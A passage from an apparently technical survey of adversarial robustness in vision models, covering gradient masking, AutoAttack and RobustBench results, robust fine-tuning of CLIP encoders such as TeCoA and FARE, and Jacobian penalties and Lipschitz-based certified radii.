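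In a control experiment, Kannan and colleagues applied the penalty to random pairs of clean images, usually from different classes. To their surprise, the network became much more robust on MNIST and SVHN. Making the scores for a 3 resemble those for a 7 would not obviously make a network less sensitive to small perturbations. But the penalty also favours small scores, as they suspected. In hindsight, the result looks like a warning that small scores may have hindered the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

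### Gradient masking and stronger tests

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because the gradients don't lead to one. The second case is called gradient masking. Training can produce it by accident, since the adversarial loss falls just as well when the attack's search fails as when the network becomes stable.

For example, if we multiply all the weights of the linear model above by 100, every label stays the same, and lowering each input value by 0.1 still changes the label. But the clean score is now 200, and the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the gradient computed in 32-bit arithmetic is exactly zero. The fast gradient sign method therefore leaves the image unchanged, and someone who tested only with this attack would wrongly conclude that the model had become robust.

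The logit-paired network masked its gradients less completely. Engstrom and colleagues plotted its loss around individual images and found a bumpier surface than an ordinary network's, with loss that was sometimes lower close to the image. Gradient steps made slow progress over this surface but eventually reached a wrong label. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), published three months later, describes the general problem.

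Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to make overestimates of robustness less likely. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step sizes automatically. One of these uses a loss that doesn't change when all class scores are multiplied by the same positive number, so scaling up the scores doesn't weaken the attack. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It uses only the class scores, so masked gradients don't affect it.

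AutoAttack lowered almost all the robust accuracies it was used to check, according to *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public ranking of robust classifiers. A late-2020 version of the ranking lists three published CIFAR-10 defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies below 0.3%. One restricts the network's hidden features, and another regularises its Jacobian. The network of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, had a robust accuracy of 44.0%, close to the 45.8% they had reported under 20-step PGD.

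A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness that an attack designed for a particular defence would find. Such adaptive attacks take a lot of work and can't be standardised, so RobustBench excludes some kinds of model that would defeat its standard test, AutoAttack, such as models designed to have zero gradients. It also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where there are signs that AutoAttack overestimates robustness.

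RobustBench measures only labels, so a high rank is not evidence that a network's embeddings would work well for search or near-duplicate detection.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255 (about 7.9/255 for TRADES). MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, currently ranks first.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
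| Ordinary training | – | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Leader in late 2020 | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Much of the progress came from larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the TRADES loss with a 10-step attack and trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the real ones. To find out how far this approach could go, they trained networks of many sizes on data sets of different sizes and quality, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

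loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. The fitted E gives a predicted ceiling near 90% for accuracy under attack, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the prediction extends the formula far beyond the data. Reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas training the study's best network took a little over 10²¹. The fit also indicated that the previous best network was too large for its training set. A network less than a third of that size, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, scored about a point higher.

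Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the attacks cause part of the remaining error. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network had misclassified. Assuming they would have recognised all the other images, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using GPT-4's answers as well, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, the network predicted the same wrong object that most of the human viewers saw. A budget of 8/255 can therefore change what a small image shows, particularly when the attack uses the gradients of a robust network.

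The study is small, and not all of the viewers' errors come from the attack, because they also made mistakes on the clean versions of these images. Invalid images account for only a minor part of the network's errors. Excluding them raises its accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the standings on RobustBench as of July 2026:

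| Data set and budget | Clean accuracy of the leader | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

MeanSparse leads in all four rows. After a network has been trained, MeanSparse removes small deviations of its features from their average. On CIFAR-10 it scores 1.6 points higher than the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, using the same architecture. Its ImageNet result can't be compared directly with the 27.9% claimed for logit pairing, because it used a perturbation budget only a quarter as large.

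The newest model on the list dates from 2024. Either robust accuracy on these data sets has hardly improved since then, or researchers have stopped submitting their models. Work on the problem continues, mostly with smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a module that can be added to existing networks. It raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 5.0 points under a combination of attacks, but modestly lowered its accuracy on clean images. Methods that alter features inside a network, such as this module and MeanSparse, can also affect the gradients that an attack relies on, so it is particularly important to test them with adaptive attacks.

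## Stabilising the embeddings of general-purpose image encoders

Adversarial training can protect the output that people will use from a classifier, because the classifier's labels are fixed in advance. Encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 instead supply embeddings to search engines, classifiers and language models that the encoders' developers may not know about, and a perturbation that moves an embedding can disturb all of these systems.

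Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, demonstrated this with two vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA contain different language models but use the same CLIP encoder. Perturbations of up to 4/255 built to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions also lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5. Perturbations built for LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. (The score, CIDEr, compares a caption with captions written by people and can exceed 100.)

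An attacker doesn't need to know the task. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked PaliGemma by turning the output of its image encoder, SigLIP, away from its original direction, without using any questions or answers. With a budget of 3/255, PaliGemma's accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 77.1% to 51.8% under PGD and to 32.7% under SIA, which averages its gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image.

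### Triplets with a perturbed image

Early work on robust embeddings used metric learning, which trains a network on distances between images. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) combines the usual classification loss with a triplet loss in which at least one image is adversarial. The triplet loss trains the network to place a perturbed image closer to an image of the same class than to one of another class, in the features of the layer before the class scores. To save time, the method uses PGD to maximise only the classification loss, so it may miss the perturbation that would raise the triplet loss most.

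*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) attacks the distances between embeddings directly. One version perturbs a single image of a pair or triplet to raise the metric-learning loss, and another searches within the perturbation budget for the image whose embedding is furthest from the original's. Both methods still require information about which images belong together. They also do not constrain where the embeddings learned in training lie, so a system built on an existing encoder might have to be retrained.

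### Class names as targets

In 2023, Mao and colleagues adapted adversarial training to CLIP. Their method, TeCoA, fine-tunes the image encoder φ and leaves the text encoder ψ unchanged. For an image x of class y, it minimises

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −log [exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ)))],

where z is the perturbed image and tₖ is a short text for class k, such as "A photo of a dog". This is ordinary adversarial training, with the cosines between the image and the 1,000 ImageNet class texts as class scores.

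Schlarmann and colleagues point out two faults in this loss. It depends only on those 1,000 texts, so training can distort the embedding's position relative to any other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the embedding's length, so training could double the length of some embeddings and halve others without changing the loss. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the embeddings without normalising them, so they would then receive unfamiliar inputs.

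A third weakness is the perturbations the method trains on. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) perturbed 10,000 ImageNet images with different aims and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting CLIP embeddings and those of the clean image, its class text and a detailed caption.

| Aim of the perturbation | Clean image | Class text | Caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
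| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Raise the classification loss (TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Move away from the clean image | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Move away from the caption | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

An attack on the class label moves the embedding much less than an attack on the embedding itself. TeCoA therefore trains the encoder on smaller movements than an attacker can cause. Its loss also barely penalises changes to details that don't affect the class, such as the colour of a car, although an image search may depend on them.

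### The original embedding as a target

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a method without labels or texts, called FARE. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and fine-tune φ to minimise

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂².

The frozen copy computes the embedding of each clean image once. PGD then searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's output furthest from this fixed target, and the training step reduces that distance.

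This distance controls both stability and fidelity to the original encoder. Let m be the largest distance between the new embedding and the target over all perturbations within the budget. The clean image is within the budget, so its new embedding lies at most m from its old one. By the triangle inequality, no perturbation within the budget can move the new embedding more than 2m from its clean position. PGD only estimates m, so a bound computed from that estimate is not guaranteed.

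The frozen target also prevents collapse to a constant embedding, because the original embeddings of different images differ.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an image's embedding stays close to the original, its cosine similarity to any text changes little. For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, the cosine can change by at most 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1. Waseda and colleagues measured an average cosine of only 0.285 between clean images and their class texts, so a change of 0.1 could still reorder similar classes.

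However, FARE also preserves the original encoder's mistakes on clean images. If the training set contains a photograph and a heavily compressed copy, the training target for each is its original embedding, even if the two embeddings are far apart. FARE therefore has no direct way to repair instability under distortions that exceed its perturbation budget.

### Random compression and a fidelity term

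Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP against such distortions. Their loss for an image x is

−cos(f′(x), f′(P(x, k))) − λ cos(f(x), f′(x)),

where f is the original encoder, f′ the new one, and P(x, k) a distorted copy with a randomly chosen strength k. The first term is a stability loss, and the second replaces the task loss of stability training with fidelity to the original encoder.

They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 for 50 epochs on 20,000 ImageNet images, with JPEG copies at quality 30 to 70. The table below gives the radius of the smallest ball containing an image's embeddings under JPEG compression, and the accuracy on clean images. The first row comes from their earlier measurements of the same encoder.

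| Fidelity weight λ | Average radius | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0.084 | 68.4% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 68.0% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.3% |

Without the fidelity term, the embeddings hardly move under compression, but accuracy is close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Training may have given all images the same embedding, or it may have rotated all the image embeddings together. A rotation would keep the distances between images unchanged, but accuracy would still collapse because CLIP compares images with fixed text embeddings. A nearest-neighbour search among images could distinguish the two cases.

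With λ = 1, the radius shrinks by nearly a third and accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues report fine-tuned accuracy for clean images only, so it is unclear how many predicted labels the smaller movement keeps from changing under compression. They leave adversarial perturbations to future work.

### FARE and TeCoA on labels

Schlarmann and colleagues compared FARE and TeCoA using CLIP ViT-L/14. They fine-tuned each encoder for two epochs on ImageNet with 10-step PGD, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They tested the encoders with the first two attacks in AutoAttack, running each for 100 steps. "Other" is the average over 13 data sets that neither method used for fine-tuning.

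| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | Other, clean | Other, 2/255 | Other, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training, but loses more accuracy on other data sets. The fairest comparison is between encoders with similar clean accuracy on those other data sets. FARE trained at 4/255 has slightly higher clean accuracy there than TeCoA trained at 2/255, and it also withstands both attacks better.

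FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA when both are trained and attacked at 4/255 is less meaningful. It comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which FARE scores 50.0% without an attack and 50.2% with one. An encoder that can't tell the classes apart may look perfectly robust. Without PCAM, both methods average between 30.9% and 31.0%.

The frozen target also preserves less of the original encoder's accuracy on images that differ greatly from the training set. Without an attack, the original encoder scored 62.6% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, while FARE trained at 2/255 scored 25.4% and TeCoA 26.1%.

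### Vision-language models with a replaced encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5 7B without retraining any other part. They measured clean scores on all available test images and used 500 random ones for attacks meant to worsen the captions or answers.

| Encoder and training budget | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, 4/255 | VQAv2 questions, clean | VQAv2 questions, 4/255 |
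| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE's advantage here is larger on clean images than under attack, as one would expect from a method that keeps embeddings close to their original values. Even with the most robust encoder, LLaVA's caption score under attack is well below half its score on clean images.

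Making LLaVA output one particular sentence is harder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences, including false financial advice, on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps. The attack always succeeded against the original encoder, even at 2/255. At 4/255, it never succeeded against encoders trained with FARE or TeCoA at that budget. With no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate on similar images could still be as high as about 2%. The 10,000 steps were necessary because an attack with 500 steps was much less successful.

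These results contradict a claim by Belousov and colleagues that adversarial training can't protect a frozen encoder in a vision-language model without retraining the whole model. FARE avoids this retraining because it trains the encoder to match the embeddings that the language model already works with. However, Belousov and colleagues refer to SigLIP in PaliGemma, while Schlarmann and colleagues tested only models with CLIP.

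### Richer texts and web images

Later methods mostly keep text in the objective but try to broaden it. Waseda and colleagues generate detailed captions for ImageNet images and look for perturbations that move the embedding away from both the caption and the clean image. Across 16 other data sets, the resulting encoder averaged 51.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA. Waseda and colleagues also report that their encoder had the highest average accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

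*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single class text with several descriptions written by a language model, because perturbations aimed at "A photo of a …" often fail against other wording. In the paper's test on six kinds of animal, every such perturbation reduced the image's similarity to the short text, but only 64.8% reduced its similarity to richer descriptions. The method, SAFT, keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name, to exclude invented details, and perturbs images to reduce their average similarity to all five.

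SAFT was also tested on CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller encoder, which was fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and evaluated on 15 other data sets. Under 100-step PGD, SAFT averaged 35.4% accuracy, 3.9 points more than TGA-ZSR, the best earlier method in the comparison. Under AutoAttack, it averaged 30.1%, and its lead shrank to 1.2 points.

*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces TGA-ZSR, which uses the class text to find the relevant parts of an image and trains the encoder to keep its attention there under attack. The paper reports robust accuracy 23.84% higher than FARE's and clean accuracy 3.41% lower. TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy varies widely across independent tests under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues measured 28.9% at 1/255 after training on Tiny-ImageNet. Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet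 with the released code and measured 0.07% at the same budget. Waseda and colleagues, who also trained on ImageNet, measured 10.3% at 4/255.

An encoder can't be more robust under a larger perturbation budget than under a smaller one, so the two versions trained on ImageNet must differ in some important way, unless one evaluation is faulty. The version trained by Xing and colleagues did far better under PGD than under AutoAttack, which suggests that the training masked the gradients. The method's robustness seems to depend heavily on training details.

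Xing and colleagues changed the training images as well as the texts. Their method, AdvFLYP, imitates CLIP's original training with one million image–text pairs from the web. In a batch of N pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the cosine between image i and text j. The loss for image i is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates the pairs. The full loss also includes the same expression with images and texts exchanged. PGD perturbs all the images in the batch together to raise this loss, and training adjusts the image encoder to lower it. The other texts in the batch take the place of a fixed list of classes.

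A fuller version adds a feature penalty and a probability penalty. The feature penalty keeps the new encoder's embedding of the perturbed image close to both its embedding of the clean image and the original encoder's embedding of the *perturbed* image. The second target differs from FARE's, because the perturbation may also have moved the original encoder's output. The probability penalty applies the same comparisons to the probabilities that the image matches each text. The feature penalty alone raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% but raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.1 points. The probability penalty alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

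Xing and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on ImageNet, so their results are comparable. All encoders in the next table are CLIP ViT-B/32, with a budget of 1/255 in training and testing. The figures are averages over 14 data sets. PMG-AFT is a version of TeCoA that also keeps the class probabilities close to those of the original CLIP.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
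| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

These figures aren't comparable with those of Schlarmann and colleagues, who used a larger encoder, larger training perturbations, other data sets and only part of AutoAttack. The protection in this table doesn't extend far beyond the perturbation size used in training. At 4/255, AdvFLYP with both penalties scored only 4.0%.

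FARE is 11 points behind TeCoA under attack here, although it did as well or better in its developers' own test at 4/255. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), the two are almost level under AutoAttack, at 37.2% for FARE and 37.6% for TeCoA over 15 data sets. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing encoders at a single training budget. FARE's clean accuracy is 8 points higher than TeCoA's in the table above, so a larger training budget might have made it more robust while keeping its clean accuracy close to TeCoA's. The attacks also target class labels, which favours methods that train against such attacks.

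### Perturbed text

CLIP's text encoder can also be unstable. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, apply FARE's objective to sentences:

max over S′ of ‖ψ(S′) − ψ₀(S)‖₂²,

where ψ₀ is the original text encoder and S′ differs from the sentence S by at most k inserted, deleted or replaced characters. PGD can't search over whole characters, so their method, LEAF, tries a space at 50 random positions and chooses the position with the highest loss. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the worst. This takes 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for an earlier attack, and gives nearly the same robustness after training.

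Changing a single character can change what a sentence means, as when "cat" becomes "car". Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore exclude changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell to 65.5%, from 74.7% for a FARE image encoder with the original text encoder.

On AG-News, a set of news texts sorted by topic, LEAF raised CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy under one-character attacks from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training with a random change instead of a search gave about half of this gain. Because FARE and LEAF both use the original embeddings as targets, one can fine-tune the image and text encoders separately and still compare their outputs. Only pairs in which both encoders were robust withstood attacks on both images and text.

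### Matching images when someone wants to evade it

Someone who wants a reposted picture to evade a copy detector can use the label-free attack on embeddings. Waseda and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.271 between clean and perturbed CLIP embeddings after such an attack. When Mendez and colleagues tested CLIP on near-duplicates, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 for a match. They may have used a different version of CLIP, but the gap is so large that most perturbed copies would probably escape detection.

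Belousov and colleagues tested the effect on image search with DINOv2 ViT-S/14 and photographs of Oxford landmarks. They perturbed images by at most 3/255 to reduce the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings, and also tried to remove the perturbation by processing the images before encoding them. One method was dithering, which rounds each colour to a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. The table gives the mean average precision, which is 100% when all the correct pictures rank above the others.

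| Processing before the encoder | Clean | PGD | SIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Mirroring | 85.5% | 82.0% | 4.0% |
| JPEG compression | 84.6% | 82.7% | 12.8% |
| Blur | 82.1% | 81.6% | 75.0% |
| Dithering to three levels, then blur | 77.1% | 75.7% | 71.6% |

Without processing, a barely visible perturbation makes the search useless. The PGD perturbation is easy to disrupt because it depends on the exact position and value of each pixel. SIA perturbations survive mirroring and compression much better. For this task, a blur alone works better than dithering to three levels followed by the same blur, although Belousov and colleagues propose dithering.

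In these tests, the attacker didn't know about the processing. Belousov and colleagues also tried attackers who imitate the rounding, and report that the defence holds. The attack they describe leaves out the blur, which is a fixed weighted average and so is easy to include in a gradient calculation. The 75.0% for blur alone may therefore greatly overstate how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

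FARE looks like a more direct remedy, since its objective limits the movement that such an attacker tries to maximise. But the tests of FARE, TeCoA and their successors described above measure labels, captions and answers, not whether an embedding stays within a matching threshold. The attacker also doesn't have to stay within a budget of 4/255. A cropped or mirrored copy with a caption across it may also move the embedding outside the threshold, and training against small pixel changes doesn't cover these edits.

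The rule for combining evidence also affects how easy evasion is. The final dataset by Mendez and colleagues requires two methods to agree on a match, so an attacker has to defeat only one of them. If a match by either method were enough, the attacker would have to defeat both, but the results would include the false matches of both methods.

The same applies to provenance systems that depend on embeddings, such as the watermark by Yossef and colleagues. An attacker can try to change a genuine image's embedding until the system no longer recognises the image. Sabour and colleagues' attack could instead make an innocent image match a blocked one.

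## Limiting sensitivity directly, and guarantees of stability

Stability training and adversarial training both perturb images and train the network to tolerate the changes, so a perturbation not used in training may still change the output. Another approach is to limit the network's sensitivity directly. Penalising the Jacobian does this at the training images. Stricter methods bound the sensitivity at every input and so give a certified radius, a distance from an input within which the prediction provably can't change.

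### Penalising the Jacobian

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed the first such penalty, double backpropagation, in the early 1990s. To improve accuracy on new images, they added the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, ‖∇ₓ loss‖², to the training loss. One backpropagation pass computes this gradient, and a second computes the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights.

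For a softmax classifier, the gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the Jacobian of the class scores, p lists the class probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) points out that the penalty therefore restrains the scores in only one direction. When the network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, p − y is close to zero, so the penalty is too, even when J is large.

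Penalising ‖J‖_F², the sum of all squared entries of the Jacobian, avoids this gap. Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio proposed it in 2014 as a defence against adversarial examples, but they considered that it required too much computation, so they penalised the Jacobian of each layer separately. Later researchers found that the layer-by-layer version lowered clean accuracy and added little robustness.

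The exact penalty needs one backpropagation per class score, or 1,000 per image for ImageNet. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, replaced these with a single random projection and lost no accuracy. Judy Hoffman, Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida used the same estimate in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* and tested it as a defence. For a network with C class scores, it works as follows:

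1. Draw a random vector v of length 1 with C entries.
2. Compute the weighted sum v·f(x), which is a single number, and backpropagate it to the pixels. The result is Jᵀv.
3. Use C‖Jᵀv‖² as the estimate of ‖J‖_F².

The entries of v are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1/C, so the estimate is right on average. Suppose there are two scores, and their rows in J are perpendicular with lengths 3 and 1. Then ‖J‖_F² is 10. The vector (1, 0) gives an estimate of 18, (0, 1) gives 2, and (0.6, 0.8) gives 7.8. With ten classes, the standard deviation for one image can reach 1.2 times the true value, but for the average of 100 images with similar norms it is at most about 12%. (One formula in the paper omits the factor C, but the algorithm includes it.)

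On MNIST, using one random vector per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as much computation as training without it on MNIST, and about twice as much for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

One can also draw the random vector u in pixel space and compute Ju in a forward pass, as *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes. Stability training with a squared distance approaches this method as its noise becomes weaker, but this method computes the derivative exactly.

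The next table gives the results of Hoffman and colleagues for two small convolutional networks.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ‖J‖_F | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ‖J‖_F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

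The penalty made the Jacobian about 30 times smaller and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Dropout gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 but also the largest Jacobian, so a more accurate network isn't necessarily more stable.

A smaller Jacobian is weak evidence of stability by itself, because dividing every class score by 30 would shrink it just as much without changing any predicted label or decision boundary. The attack results are more informative. On MNIST, the penalised network withstood Gaussian noise, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (an optimiser-based search for a short successful perturbation) better than networks with weight decay or dropout. Gains were similar on CIFAR-10 under noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but adding the penalty to adversarial training gave mixed results under strong PGD attacks. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that PGD, a simpler search, missed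 some short perturbations, and AutoAttack was not yet available.

### Why a small slope guarantees nothing nearby

The Jacobian describes a network's response at one point, and the response can change abruptly a short distance away. For example, suppose a network has a single input x and outputs 1000 × max(0, x − 0.001). At the training example x = 0, the slope is zero, so a Jacobian penalty has nothing to reduce, yet raising x by 0.01 raises the output by 9. Real networks have many rectified units that are off for a given image, and a perturbation can switch them on in the same way.

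Finlay and colleagues tried to control the worst slope rather than the average one by penalising the largest loss gradient in each batch. They trained a ResNeXt-34, a relative of ResNet, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Steepest slope of any class score on test images | Median ℓ2 length of successful perturbations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 13.7 | 0.09 |
| One-step adversarial training (ℓ2) | 5.2 | 0.30 |
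| Adversarial training, gradient penalty and tanh layer | 1.3 | 0.56 |

The last network adds both the penalty and a tanh layer, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The tanh layer squashes the class scores, which may also have made the attack's search harder.

Finlay and colleagues describe their robustness guarantees as verifiable, but the guarantee requires the network's steepest slope over all inputs (its Lipschitz constant), and the steepest slope found on a set of test images is only a lower bound on that. If the true constant were 130 instead of 1.3, the guaranteed distance would be a hundred times too long. Multiplying the slope limits of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but for their networks that bound was between 10¹² and 10²³.

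### The certified radius

The guarantee for labels that Avant and Morgansen used has a short derivation. Suppose that L is a valid Lipschitz constant for the class scores. A perturbation δ then moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The most efficient way to close the gap between the two highest scores is to lower one by a and raise the other by a. This moves the vector by √2 · a and closes the gap by 2a. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂, and the label can't change as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than

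R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L).

With a gap of 2 and L = 1, the certified radius is 1.41. With the layer bound for AlexNet, it is about 0.000002. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the radius, because it multiplies L by ten as well.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that once L is known, the certificate takes no more computation than the prediction. It also points out that the certificate guarantees stability and not correctness, so a misclassified image can have a large certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given length. *LiST* (2026) explains that a network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

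A tighter bound on the network's slope can enlarge the certified radius without retraining. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) bounds the slope only in a region around each image. In its test, the average certified radius was 6.14 times as large as with the product of the layers' individual bounds. For a bound as loose as AlexNet's, a factor of six makes no practical difference, so most work in this area builds a limit on the slope into the network.

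### Training with bounded layers

Moustapha Cissé and colleagues took an early step in this direction in 2017 with Parseval networks. They add a penalty for each weight matrix W,

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero when all singular values of W are 1, which means that the layer preserves the length of every change. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on this penalty, with a suitable step size, is the same as a standard algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. A singular value of 0.5 moves to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps.

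In practice, training takes only a few such steps between updates for the task loss, and those updates pull the weights away from orthogonality again. The layers end up only nearly orthogonal, and singular values slightly above 1 compound across layers. If the largest singular value is 1.05 in each of 20 layers, the bound for the whole network is about 2.7 instead of 1.

Lipschitz-margin training, which Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds the certified radius into the task loss. Each training step computes an upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant from its current layers, then subtracts √2 · Lε from the correct class's score before the softmax. Suppose the correct class scores 3, the next class scores 1, and the target radius ε is 1. If L = 1, the corrected score is 1.59, which is still the highest, so the prediction is certified at that radius. If L = 2, the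 corrected score is 0.17, so the loss is high even though the predicted label is right. Training can lower the loss by widening the gap between the scores or by reducing L.

In *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019) judge that Parseval networks had limited success compared with early adversarial training and that Lipschitz-margin training did better.

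Later methods make every layer orthogonal by construction. One of them starts from an unrestricted matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weights, where exp is the matrix exponential. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the result is always a rotation, and θ determines only the angle. The layer can't increase the size of a change in its input, whatever values θ takes during training.

Convolutions are harder to constrain in this way. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it just shifts the image, possibly with the sign reversed. The proof assumes that pixels leaving one edge return at the opposite one. The network therefore has no learned convolutions. It shifts some of its features by one position in each direction and mixes the features at each position with orthogonal matrices. Each update multiplies these matrices by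 another that is very nearly a rotation, and the algorithm removes the accumulated small errors once per pass through the training data. This takes little enough computation to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

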